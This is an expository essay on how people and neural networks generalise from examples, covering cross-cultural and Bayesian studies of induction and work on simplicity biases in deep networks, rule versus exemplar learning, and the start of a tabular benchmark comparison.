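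The participants' explanations suggest a reason for the difference. One Itzaj woman had to choose between a disease of rats and pocket mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She preferred the rats and mice, although they are the less diverse pair. She said that tapirs and squirrels probably caught their disease from a bat bite, whereas rats and mice are close enough companions to pass one on directly. She drew on what she knew about how forest animals live together rather than treating the disease as a blank property.

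A study of tree experts in the Chicago area found that great knowledge of nature does not always have this effect. Each expert compared two new diseases and said which was likely to spread to more other kinds of tree. For instance, one disease affected white pine and weeping willow, and the other affected two kinds of birch. Taxonomists chose the disease that affected the more diverse pair on 86% of trials and landscapers on 71%, but park maintenance workers on only 27%. Many maintenance workers argued that the birch disease had more chances to spread because birches are very susceptible and widely planted. These results show that the difference is not simply between Americans and Maya, or between experts and novices. Coley and his co-authors do not claim to know which aspect of the experts' work or training matters. For example, the maintenance workers generally had less formal education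 than the others.

Diverse evidence is therefore not always stronger. It helps when it rules out rival hypotheses that similar cases would not. For example, finding a disease in wolves and deer rules out the hypothesis that it is confined to the dog family, whereas finding it in wolves and coyotes does not. But if the serious rivals concern how the disease spreads, finding it in two distantly related animals may rule out very little. Diverse cases can also share a feature that suggests a narrow conclusion. Penguins and polar bears are very different, but a property they share may be an adaptation to cold. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* aims to cover such cases by relating the strength of an argument to whatever connection between the animals seems most relevant.

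The 35% figure is evidence against treating the students' answers as typical of human beings. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran conclude from a longer series of studies that results from the usual populations in industrialised societies often don't generalise to humanity as a whole. The figure doesn't show that the Itzaj reason badly, because the disease problems have no obviously correct answer.

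In another comparison, Coley and colleagues asked Itzaj participants and students at Northwestern University how confidently they would extend a property to categories of different breadth. Earlier work had found that American students' knowledge is organised mainly around broad categories such as tree and fish, so the researchers expected the students to generalise confidently at that level. Instead, both groups were confident about conclusions covering all oaks or all trout, and much less confident about conclusions covering all trees or all fish. The researchers suggest that the groups arrive at this preference in different ways. The Itzaj can draw on experience, while the students may infer from names such as "red oak" that oaks are an important kind. If so, people can rank hypotheses the same way without reasoning alike.

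### The order of the questions

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021), in *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, studied a form of generalisation that depends little on knowledge of any particular subject. Each of 120 participants watched once as a "magic stone" touched an ordinary stone and changed its colour or shape. If a blue square magic stone turns a red diamond blue, for example, magic stones might turn everything blue, give other stones their own colour, or do so only if they are square. Participants then predicted the results for 15 new pairs, choosing from nine possible stones each time.

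Half the participants began with pairs that differed from the original in a single feature and worked towards pairs that differed in every feature. The others answered in the opposite order. Agreement between participants, measured on an index where 1 means almost complete agreement, averaged 0.83 for those who began with similar pairs and 0.77 for those who began with dissimilar ones. When people disagreed at the start, they went on disagreeing, even about the last pairs, which closely resembled the event they had all seen.

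Forgetting can't easily explain this, because a summary of the event stayed on the screen and the animation played again between questions. The two groups also had the same evidence, since nobody learned whether any prediction was correct. A learner who applied Bayes' rule to the original event would make the same 15 predictions regardless of the order of the questions.

To explain the effect, Zhao and colleagues propose that people commit themselves to their own guesses. In their model, the learner assigns each new pair either to an existing category, with its causal law, or to a new category with a law drawn from the prior. Before it considers the features of the stones, the model gives the i-th pair a probability of

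α / (i − 1 + α)

of starting a new category. The best-fitting value of α was 0.38, which makes the probability about 28% for the first new pair. A very dissimilar pair is more likely than this to start a category. Someone who meets such a pair first may therefore invent a law for it and then apply that law to later pairs, including some that belong with the original event.

The model fitted the answers better than a version that treated every question separately, scoring 5,494 against 5,518 on a measure where lower is better. Both scores are far below the 7,910 for random guessing, so most of the pattern in people's answers doesn't depend on order. Each participant saw only one order, so the experiment can't show how much a different order would have changed any individual's answers.

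In a second experiment, 102 people saw six examples of a magic stone changing an ordinary one. The change depended on features of both stones. Agreement among participants was higher when one magic stone acted on six different ordinary stones (0.89) than when six magic stones acted on one ordinary stone (0.85). With six magic stones, almost half the participants proposed laws that held only for certain stones, but with one magic stone very few did. Many people seem to attribute a causal law mainly to the object that acts.

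### How the examples were chosen

Two people with the same prior and the same examples can also disagree because they make different assumptions about where the examples came from. Suppose a plant has survived at 21, 24 and 27 degrees. One hypothesis is that it survives between 20 and 30 degrees, and another is between 15 and 35. A gardener who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing the examples wants to know whether the plant would survive at 33.

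If someone chose the three temperatures without regard to the plant and then checked whether it survived, both hypotheses predict survival every time. They remain equally likely, so the probability of survival at 33 degrees is 1/2. Psychologists call this way of choosing examples *weak sampling*. In *strong sampling*, someone picks the examples from the temperatures at which the plant survives. Each example is then twice as probable under the narrow range as under the wide one, because the probability is spread over 10 degrees instead of 20. After three examples the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow range, and the probability of survival at 33 degrees falls to 1/9.

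In 2012 Navarro, Dry and Lee tested a model in which people may believe in a mixture of the two. If θ is the weight on strong sampling, and the possible temperatures cover 40 degrees, the probability of each example under a hypothesis of width w is

θ/w + (1 − θ)/40.

With θ = 1/2, the probability of survival at 33 degrees is about 18%. In two experiments with similar problems, most people's answers fitted some mixture of the kinds of sampling, but the weight given to each kind varied widely between people and also depended on the structure of the examples. These differences are in the likelihood, not in the prior or Bayes' rule.

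### Shepard's law

The case for a common procedure begins with a law of generalisation that Roger Shepard proposed as universal in 1987. Under this law, the probability of generalising from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Researchers estimate that distance from people's judgments or from how often people confuse the two things. Shepard found the pattern with colours, shapes and speech sounds, and in pigeons as well as people.

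He also offered a reason for it. Suppose an animal finds that a berry of a certain colour is good to eat, and assumes that the edible colours form a continuous range around it. The animal doesn't know the width of the range, s, or where in the range its berry lies. A berry whose colour is at a distance d from the first falls inside the range with probability 1 − d/s if s is greater than d, and otherwise can't fall inside it. If the animal's weights for the possible widths follow the density (s/μ²)e^(−s/μ), averaging over the widths gives

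g(d) = ∫ from d to ∞ of (1 − d/s)(s/μ²)e^(−s/μ) ds = e^(−d/μ).

The willingness to generalise is then about 37% at distance μ and 14% at twice that distance. Other densities give other curves, but all of them fall with distance and never become steeper. The general shape therefore follows from uncertainty about the range, with only a few assumptions about what the animal expects.

Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, argue that memory and induction share this process. They showed 80 students pictures of ten large dogs. Half the students had to remember the pictures, and half learned that the dogs had "beta cells". At the test, the first group said which pictures they had seen before, and the second said which dogs had beta cells. The second group accepted more new dogs, as one would expect, but the two groups' answers rose and fell together from picture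 to picture, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. Putting new dogs in the frames that had surrounded the original pictures affected both tasks in a similar way. Hayes and colleagues could fit both sets of answers with one model, which adds up

e^(−c × distance)

over all the remembered dogs. A larger c means narrower generalisation.

Such results describe groups, however, and *Individual Differences, Dual Processes, and Induction* (2010) warns that averages hide differences between people. An average can follow an exponential curve even if no individual does. Suppose each person generalises fully up to some distance and not at all beyond it. If the share of people whose limit exceeds d is e^(−d/μ), the average is exactly Shepard's curve.

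Shepard's law also doesn't specify how to measure distance. A whale is close to a bear in anatomy and to a tuna in behaviour, and the law applies only after a measure has been chosen.

### One rule with different priors

Bayesian models deal with this by assigning people different priors for different questions. Suppose you learn that cats have a certain property and wonder whether lions and mice have it too. If the property is a gene, lions seem more likely to share it, because they are close relatives of cats. If it is a disease, mice may seem more likely, because cats eat mice. The table gives one possible prior for each case. The only evidence is that cats have the property, so Bayes' rule eliminates every hypothesis in which they lack it and doubles the probability of each of the others.

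| Animals with the property | Prior for a gene | Prior for a disease | Gene, given cats | Disease, given cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Cats and lions | 25% | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Cats and mice | 5% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Any hypothesis without cats | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The probability of having the gene is 70% for lions and 30% for mice. For the disease, these probabilities are reversed. The generalisations are opposite even though the evidence and the updating rule are the same.

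Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2009 how to derive such priors from a person's knowledge instead of writing them down by hand. They built four models, all of which use Bayes' rule. The *taxonomic* model places animals on a family tree and assumes that close relatives tend to share properties. The *causal* model can represent a food web along which a disease passes from prey to predator. The other two models handle properties that depend on location and properties that appear above a threshold, such as a certain size or strength.

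This is a strong reply to the evidence of diversity in human reasoning. On this view, people all use one procedure but bring different knowledge and expectations to it. That could explain why a single person relies on anatomy when reasoning about livers and on behaviour when reasoning about zig-zags. It could also explain why Michigan students and Itzaj Maya disagree about diseases, if the students' priors follow the family tree and the Itzaj's follow the ecology of the forest. Even rule and exemplar learners might differ only in how much prior probability they give to broad rules.

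### Testing a theory with free priors

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in 2012 that Bayesian explanations like these can fit almost any result, because modellers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for errors after seeing the data. In the cat example, a modeller could find a prior to fit any pair of answers about lions and mice. Bowers and Davis also complained that modellers rarely compare their accounts with non-Bayesian ones.

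Thomas Griffiths and his colleagues replied the same year that the critics had misunderstood what the models are for. They argued that Bayesian inference is a framework for building theories, and that researchers should judge it by how productive those theories are compared with the alternatives. A particular model with a stated prior can fail a test, and a researcher can use one without claiming that people reason optimally.

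The reply defends Bayesian modelling as a research programme but weakens the evidence the programme can provide for the descriptive claim. If no result could count against the framework, its success in fitting many results is not evidence that all people follow Bayes' rule. To test the claim, researchers need some way to limit the priors.

One way is to ask the same person several linked questions. Suppose someone estimates how likely cats, lions and mice are to have a property, and then how likely each is to have it given that one of the others does. That makes nine answers. In a Bayesian model, six numbers determine all of them: the probabilities for the three animals and for the three pairs. Whatever the prior, the answers must satisfy equations such as

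P(lions | cats) / P(cats | lions) = P(lions) / P(cats).

Heit describes a finding by Susan Carey to which this constraint could apply. Children aged six and under who learned that people have a spleen tended to conclude that dogs have one too, but they were much less willing to reason from dogs to people. If a child rated the first conclusion 80% likely and the second 40%, the equation would require that, before learning either fact, the child had thought dogs twice as likely as people to have a spleen. Asking the child would test this. The equation holds only if the child treats each fact simply as true. A child who thinks the experimenter chose people as an especially good example may give answers that violate the equation and still follow Bayes' rule.

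Carey's result shows why it can be hard to tell a change in reasoning from a change in knowledge. Older children generalised less from humans and paid more attention to differences between kinds of animal. They might have learned to reason differently, or they might have reasoned in the same way with more knowledge of animals. Heit is inclined towards the second explanation when the results are taken on their own.

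Rehder's ant experiment tests the effect of knowledge more cleanly, because the experimenter decided who knew about the thick blood, so the change in people's answers must have come from that fact. The evidence from the Itzaj and the tree experts is more ambiguous. Their explanations fit the idea that ecological knowledge changed their priors, but nobody assigned that knowledge at random, and a person who justifies an answer by ecology may be following a different procedure.

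The magic stones experiment suggests that the order effect comes from the procedure people use to choose hypotheses. Differences in prior knowledge can't explain it, since chance decided which order each person received and no new evidence arrived between the questions. Zhao and colleagues' model is partly Bayesian, but they have to add that people treat their own guesses as facts. Everyone might share that habit, so the order effect doesn't prove that people follow different procedures. It does show that any procedure they share isn't Bayes' rule applied to the evidence alone.

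## Experiments on the preferences of neural networks

Psychologists can rarely separate what people already know from how they reason. Researchers can come much closer with an artificial neural network, because they choose all its training examples and can test it before training. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called *weights* set how strongly each unit affects the next layer. Training usually uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the examples.

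### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then gave every training photograph a random label and trained the same networks again. The table gives their results when they used none of the usual techniques for discouraging complicated fits.

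| Network | Weights | Real labels: accuracy on new photographs | Random labels: accuracy on training photographs | Random labels: accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

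With real labels, all four networks fitted the training photographs perfectly. With random labels they fitted almost as well, but their accuracy on new photographs fell to the 10% expected from guessing. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

A network with more than a million weights can express a huge variety of functions, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* concludes from these results that even the functions that training can reach don't form a simple class. If they did, a network's sample error would have to be close to its true risk whatever the labels were. Random labels force a true risk of 90%, so the networks would have mislabelled about 90% of the training photographs, but they mislabelled fewer than 1%. This rules out the natural explanation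 that networks generalise because training can reach only a small, low-capacity part of the functions they can express.

The usual techniques for discouraging complicated fits do not explain the success either. Adding two of them, random cropping of the photographs and a penalty on large weights, raised the Inception network's accuracy on new photographs only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The penalty stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but other networks fitted them despite it.

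In machine learning, *interpolation* means fitting the training data perfectly (in the function-learning experiments on people, it meant prediction inside the trained range). Researchers call it *benign interpolation* when the learner still does well on new cases. The classical theorems are little help here because they limit the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a learner's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. Suppose chance determines some labels, so that even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that fits every training label has zero error on its training data and an expected error of at least 10% on new data. Its gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points however much data it has, so no theorem can show that the gap shrinks to zero.

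The four networks also differed in their accuracy on new photographs, which ranged from 51% to 86%, although all of them fitted the real labels perfectly. The network with the most weights came third. Fit can't explain these differences, so each architecture must favour different functions among the many that fit.

### The shortest weights

Training can favour one perfect fit over others even when nobody has specified a preference, and this can be seen in linear models. Suppose a pound of flour and two quarts of milk cost $5 in total, and a model has to learn the price of each. Its input is (1, 2), its target is 5, and its output is w₁ + 2w₂, where the weight w₁ is the price of a pound of flour and w₂ is the price of a quart of milk. Flour at $5 and free milk would fit the total, and so would flour at $3 and milk at $1.

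For example, gradient descent might start at (0, 0). Each step adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. If each multiple is a tenth of the remaining error, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), approaching (1, 2). The trained model's price for flour is $1, so it predicts 1 for the input (1, 0).

This is the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose weights are closest to zero. Every other exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t other than zero, and the sum of its squared weights is

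(1 + 2t)² + (2 − t)² = 5 + 5t²,

which is always more than 5. The same reasoning works for any linear model with at least as many features as examples, provided that the examples don't contradict one another. Training from zero can only add multiples of the inputs, and the only exact fit it can reach that way is the shortest.

If the receipt lists the milk in gallons, the input is (1, 0.5), because two quarts are half a gallon. Gradient descent now arrives at (4, 2), so the model predicts $4 for the flour instead of $1, and $2 for a gallon of milk. The purchase, the training method and the preference for short weights are the same as before, but changing the unit of measurement has changed which hypothesis counts as short.

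Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues proposed that a similar preference explains a pattern called *double descent*. As a learner's capacity grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts. Once the capacity is well beyond what a perfect fit to the data requires, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They suggest that this happens because a larger class contains smoother or shorter perfect fits. In the shopping example, a model whose only feature is the flour must give it a weight of 5, so the sum of squared weights is 25. Adding milk in quarts as a second feature lowers the smallest possible sum to 5, and adding one unit of a third item lowers it to about 4.2.

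Peter Bartlett and his colleagues studied linear cases in which a learned function can pass through noisy data points and still predict well. The function is the sum of a smooth part, which does the predicting, and narrow spikes, which reach the individual training points and barely affect the function elsewhere. These results come mostly from linear models and closely related ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that the minimum-norm result does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

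### A prior over Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured a network's preference directly by studying a problem small enough to analyse completely. The input is seven yes-or-no values, which gives 128 possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so it is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how much a compression method could shorten its string, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

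In one experiment, researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequencies estimate the network's prior, the probability that it computes each function before training. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

Earlier researchers had found that neural networks are biased towards simple functions, but they could not easily change this bias, so some other property might have explained the networks' success. Mingard and his co-authors used networks whose units have an S-shaped response to their input. In these networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider spread weakens the bias. They compared spreads of 1 and 8, training each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and testing it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set.

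On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the other network. On very complex targets, both did badly. A third learner, which chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data, was no better than chance on any target. Across training runs from 1,000 different starting points, the strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned a more complex one.

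Even the network with the weaker bias strongly favored simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its prior gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. It still mostly produced complex functions, because there are so many more of them. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If a function's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as probable as those of complexity 20. Measurements on the strongly biased network came close to the first case, with a nearly even spread over levels of complexity.

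The researchers also compared this soft preference with a restriction that discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The learner that chose at random did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity, and its errors grew steadily as the limit rose further. For the strongly biased network, a limit above the target's complexity made little difference. A designer who doesn't know how complex the target is can therefore rely on such a preference more safely than on a restriction, as long as the target is simple.

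One worry about this design is that changing the spread of the starting weights might also change how training proceeds. Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the same work, by predicting the outcome of training without simulating it. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of about 0.9⁶⁴, or one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. They combined such likelihoods with the measured prior to predict how complex the learned functions would be, and the prediction matched the main trends for both networks. In this small problem, gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayes' rule applied to the prior that the architecture and the starting weights create.

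### Spreadsheets and sequences

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for the same bias in larger networks and real data. They first tested whether real labels are simple. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, that label can be recorded in about log₂(1/p) bits, whereas a label chosen evenly from ten classes takes 3.3 bits. The network has compressed the labels if the recorded labels plus a full description of the network are shorter than the plain list of labels. This almost never happens with random data, since the chance that some program can shorten a random string of bits by 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular data sets they tried.

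They then gave spreadsheet data to a network designed for photographs. Convolutional networks, such as this one, apply the same small filter at every position, which suits pictures because a cat is a cat wherever it sits. The data concerned such matters as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column became one pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The network nevertheless generalised well, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to its preference for compressible functions. Their evidence is a bound on true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

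true risk ≤ sample error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the compressed classifier and n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 8 percentage points for a classifier of 1,000 bits and 26 points for one of 10,000 bits. For the spreadsheet networks, the bound came close to the error that the researchers actually measured.

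Goldblum and colleagues tested the preferences of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, over number sequences. They generated the sequences from short formulas using addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it, and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

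GPT-3 might have learned this preference from the enormous amount of text it was trained on, so the researchers also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They had it generate ten-digit sequences of 0s and 1s and measured complexity by the length of the shortest repeating block, so that 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 1. The untrained model produced low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than high-complexity ones, and the trained model did so even more strongly.

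The GPT-2 test shows that some of the preference exists before training, but repetition is a very narrow kind of simplicity. A model that tends to repeat its last few symbols would pass the test even if it had no tendency to continue 0, 3, 8, 15 correctly. The formula test covers more kinds of pattern, but only in models already trained on a great deal of text.

Andrew Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, argued in a 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, that benign interpolation needs only three things: a flexible class of functions, a training objective that requires a good fit, and a preference for simple functions among those that fit. In 2020, he and Pavel Izmailov had reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that puts a prior directly on functions. This is good evidence that the puzzle isn't specific to neural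 networks.

### Different architectures, different preferences

Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. The shopping example suggests that it comes from gradient descent. Goldblum and colleagues attribute it mostly to the architecture, because networks can generalise well even when trained without gradients, and because simple functions occupy a larger share of the possible weight settings. Mingard's Boolean experiment also suggests that the preference comes from the prior that exists before training.

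If the architecture matters so much, different architectures should have different preferences, and designers rely on this. Goyal and Bengio list the biases of common designs, noting that convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, recurrent networks do the same for patterns in time, and graph networks do the same for the objects in a network of relations. They describe such biases as "training data in disguise", since a learner without a useful bias can often compensate with more examples. They add that the advantage may be smaller on very large data sets, where a bias's imperfections are also most apparent.

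*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes the work of Damien Teney and his colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a bias towards simplicity isn't useful for every task. They traced the bias to ReLU, a standard rule for a single unit's response that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Networks built with ReLU were close to the best possible for classifying images but poor at some other tasks, including learning from spreadsheet data. This is compatible with Goldblum's result, because a preference can help a network do much better than chance on airline delays even if a different preference would help it more.

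The simplest function that fits every example may still be the wrong one. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can then recognise cows by the green background, but this shortcut fails on a cow at the beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have struggled with for decades. It suggests a very small network as a test, because if that network can solve the task, the data probably contain such a shortcut. Accuracy on held-out photographs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works there too.

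Not every network can favour every short program. Transformers, the architecture behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, spend a fixed amount of computation on each piece of input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms, including some recursive ones, and that they learn shortcuts instead. A preference for functions that are easy for a transformer to compute is therefore different from a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, even if the two often agree.

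### The missing theorem

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn accept that networks may have such preferences, but deny that calling them preferences for simplicity explains why networks generalise. The classical theorems are about simple *classes* of hypotheses, whereas the newer explanations are about the simplicity of *individual* functions, measured for example by small weights or a short description. They know of no theorem that connects this second kind of simplicity to generalisation, and they think the word "simplicity" is used in place of the missing proof.

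Goldblum's bound gives a better guarantee to a classifier with a shorter description. But it holds for any code chosen before seeing the data, so it is useful only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. This is an assumption about the data, so the bound is not a real counterexample. Other bounds use the size of a network's weights. They are theorems about the class of all functions with weights up to that size, and they are typically too loose to be informative for interpolating networks.

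Another difficulty with Wilson's argument is that the theorem he uses comes from structural risk minimisation, which trades fit for simplicity. Interpolating networks fit their training data perfectly, so they use a preference only to choose among perfect fits. Sterkenburg and his co-authors therefore wonder whether Wilson's account describes the phenomenon he set out to explain.

According to the paper, the classical theory explains a small generalisation gap without assuming anything about which class is suitable, whereas the newer explanation does so only if the functions the network favours are good ones. This is the paper's reply to the objection that the newer explanations are no weaker than the classical one because every learner needs a suitable bias.

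Sterkenburg and his co-authors consider three ways to fill the gap. One is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for instance, proposes as a basic principle of inductive reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find such a general claim hard to believe, and they note that the success of machine learning can't both support the claim and be explained by it.

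Another possible explanation is that the way people produce data leaves simple patterns for a network to find. Scientists choose what to measure, use standard instruments and sort the results into categories. A person who photographs one object at a time and labels it "cat" or "ship" has already done some of the sorting. The explanation is less convincing for language models, because their builders collect text that others wrote for their own purposes.

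The remaining option is to give up a general explanation and study one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that deep networks are well suited to exploiting the particular statistical properties of real-world photographs, including relations between distant parts of an image that follow the same pattern at different scales. Their argument resembles Norton's view that facts about a domain justify an induction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* calls the domain-by-domain approach a retreat and endorses none of the three options.

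The explanation seems to lose little by depending on facts about the data. Explaining why networks recognise photographs requires a fact about photographs, and an explanation that covered every possible data set would contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. In the Boolean experiment, Mingard and his co-authors chose the targets themselves, so they could show for that small domain that a preference for simple functions helps when the target is simple and hardly helps when it is complex.

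The evidence that targets in real data are simple is weaker than it looks. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels, so their finding that the labels compress well is close to a finding that networks can learn them. A measure of simplicity that didn't involve networks would test the claim more independently.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites research for and against the claim that classical theory has failed, and considers it unclear whether capacity bounds apply to practical networks. It tries to connect theory to practice through its own theorem about an ideal predictor with access to all existing information, and suggests that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate this predictor. Sterkenburg would object that almost any method counts as an approximation to it in some language.

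### Rules and exemplars in networks

We can't tell from a network's preference for simple functions whether it will generalise like a rule learner or an exemplar learner. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted an experiment from cognitive psychology to test this. A learner sees coloured shapes labelled with the invented names "dax" and "fep". Green things are daxes and purple things are feps, whatever their shape. The test is always a green circle, which the learner has never seen, but the training examples differ between three conditions.

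| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner favours. Dasgupta and her co-authors call this preference *feature-level bias* and measure it as accuracy on green circles minus 0.5. A learner that always follows colour scores 0.5, and one that always follows shape scores −0.5. People tend to go by shape when they name objects, so many would say "fep".

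The other two conditions separate rules from exemplars. A rule learner can infer from the added purple circle that both diamonds and circles can be feps, so shape is irrelevant and the green circle must be a dax. For an exemplar learner, the green circle now shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so similarity no longer favours either name. *Exemplar bias* is measured as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. A perfect rule learner gets 100% in both conditions and scores 0. An exemplar learner that favours neither feature drops from 100% to about 50% and scores about 0.5.

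Dasgupta and colleagues applied the test to points in a plane, text and images. They found that standard neural networks were exemplar-based and favoured some features over others. They say people typically follow the rule under partial exposure. But most of the people Herzog and Goldwater analysed on the V-shaped task described earlier were exemplar learners, so this contrast between people and networks may not extend beyond simple categories.

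The correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label is commonly used to predict such errors, but it isn't sufficient on its own. In the partial-exposure condition, the correlation between colour and shape is 0.58. Dasgupta and her co-authors show that training sets with the same correlation can lead to quite different generalisations, depending on which combinations of features are missing.

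Which kind of generalisation is better depends on the purpose. If a collection of faces contains few examples of some combination of features, an exemplar-based classifier may do badly on people who have that combination, which is unfair. A rule-based classifier would treat them like everyone else. But many real categories have exceptions, and a learner that applied one rule to every bird would wrongly conclude that penguins fly.

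### Giving a network a chosen prior

Researchers can also try to choose what a network will prefer. In the shopping example, a person who expects flour to cost about $3 can start gradient descent at (3, 0) instead of (0, 0). Training then stops at (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit closest to the starting point, and the model predicts $3.40 for flour alone. The starting weights thus act as a prior, which training changes only as much as it needs to fit the data.

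Nobody could write suitable starting weights for a large network by hand, but training can find them. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They specified a prior as a Bayesian model, drew many small artificial languages from it, and adjusted a network's starting weights until it could learn each language from a few examples. The resulting network, like the Bayesian model, learned new artificial patterns from little data. It could also learn parts of English grammar from ordinary sentences.

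If a designer can give one architecture different priors, a difference between a standard network and a person doesn't show that all networks must reason differently from people. When researchers train a network to have a suitable prior and it then generalises as people do, the result shows that such a prior is sufficient for the behaviour, but people may produce the same behaviour in another way.

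The method still requires a preference. Someone has to choose the prior from which the artificial languages come. The training must also generalise from the languages it has covered to new ones, and the counting proof applies to that step as it does to any other sequence of problems.

### From controlled training to deployed models

All these experiments are strong because researchers could change one thing and leave the rest alone. Zhang's team changed only the labels, and Mingard's changed only the starting weights. Researchers can't do this with a company's language model, because the company has usually trained it once, at great expense, in several stages, on data that outsiders can't inspect. When GPT-3 gives a high probability to 0, 3, 8, 15, the architecture may be responsible, or the sequence may have appeared in its training text. Comparing trained and untrained versions of the same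 model, as Goldblum and colleagues did with GPT-2, is one of the few ways to separate these two explanations.

Results from small networks may also fail to carry over to large ones. Mingard and colleagues explain only why networks with so much capacity generalise at all, not why some do better than others, which is what usually matters to someone choosing between two deployed models. Scale can even reverse a result. In 2022, Stephanie Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues followed up the dax and fep experiments in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*. When the relevant cases appeared in the prompt, transformers trained on artificial examples generalised mostly by exemplars. Those trained on ordinary language relied much more on rules, and the larger ones did so more than the smaller ones.

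Controlled training is therefore better at showing that a cause *can* produce a preference than at showing which preference a deployed model has. To find out which preference a deployed model has, testers have to give that model cases on which the rival hypotheses disagree, such as a cow on a beach. They can do this only for rivals they have thought of. A model that learned "saferous" instead of "safe" would pass every test in which the hidden condition held.

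## Comparisons of learning systems across tasks

Tests on carefully chosen cases can reveal which hypotheses a network prefers, but someone with data to analyse usually wants to know whether one learning system predicts best on every task. The most thorough comparisons use *tabular* data, in which each row is a case, such as a loan, and each column is an attribute, such as the borrower's income.

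### Fifty-one datasets

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets. They started with 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept those that came from a real prediction problem, had between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and met several other conditions.

Some of the methods, such as CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, were *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Others, such as TabM and RealMLP, were neural networks trained from scratch on each dataset. *Foundation models* for tables, such as TabPFN, are networks already trained on many other tables.

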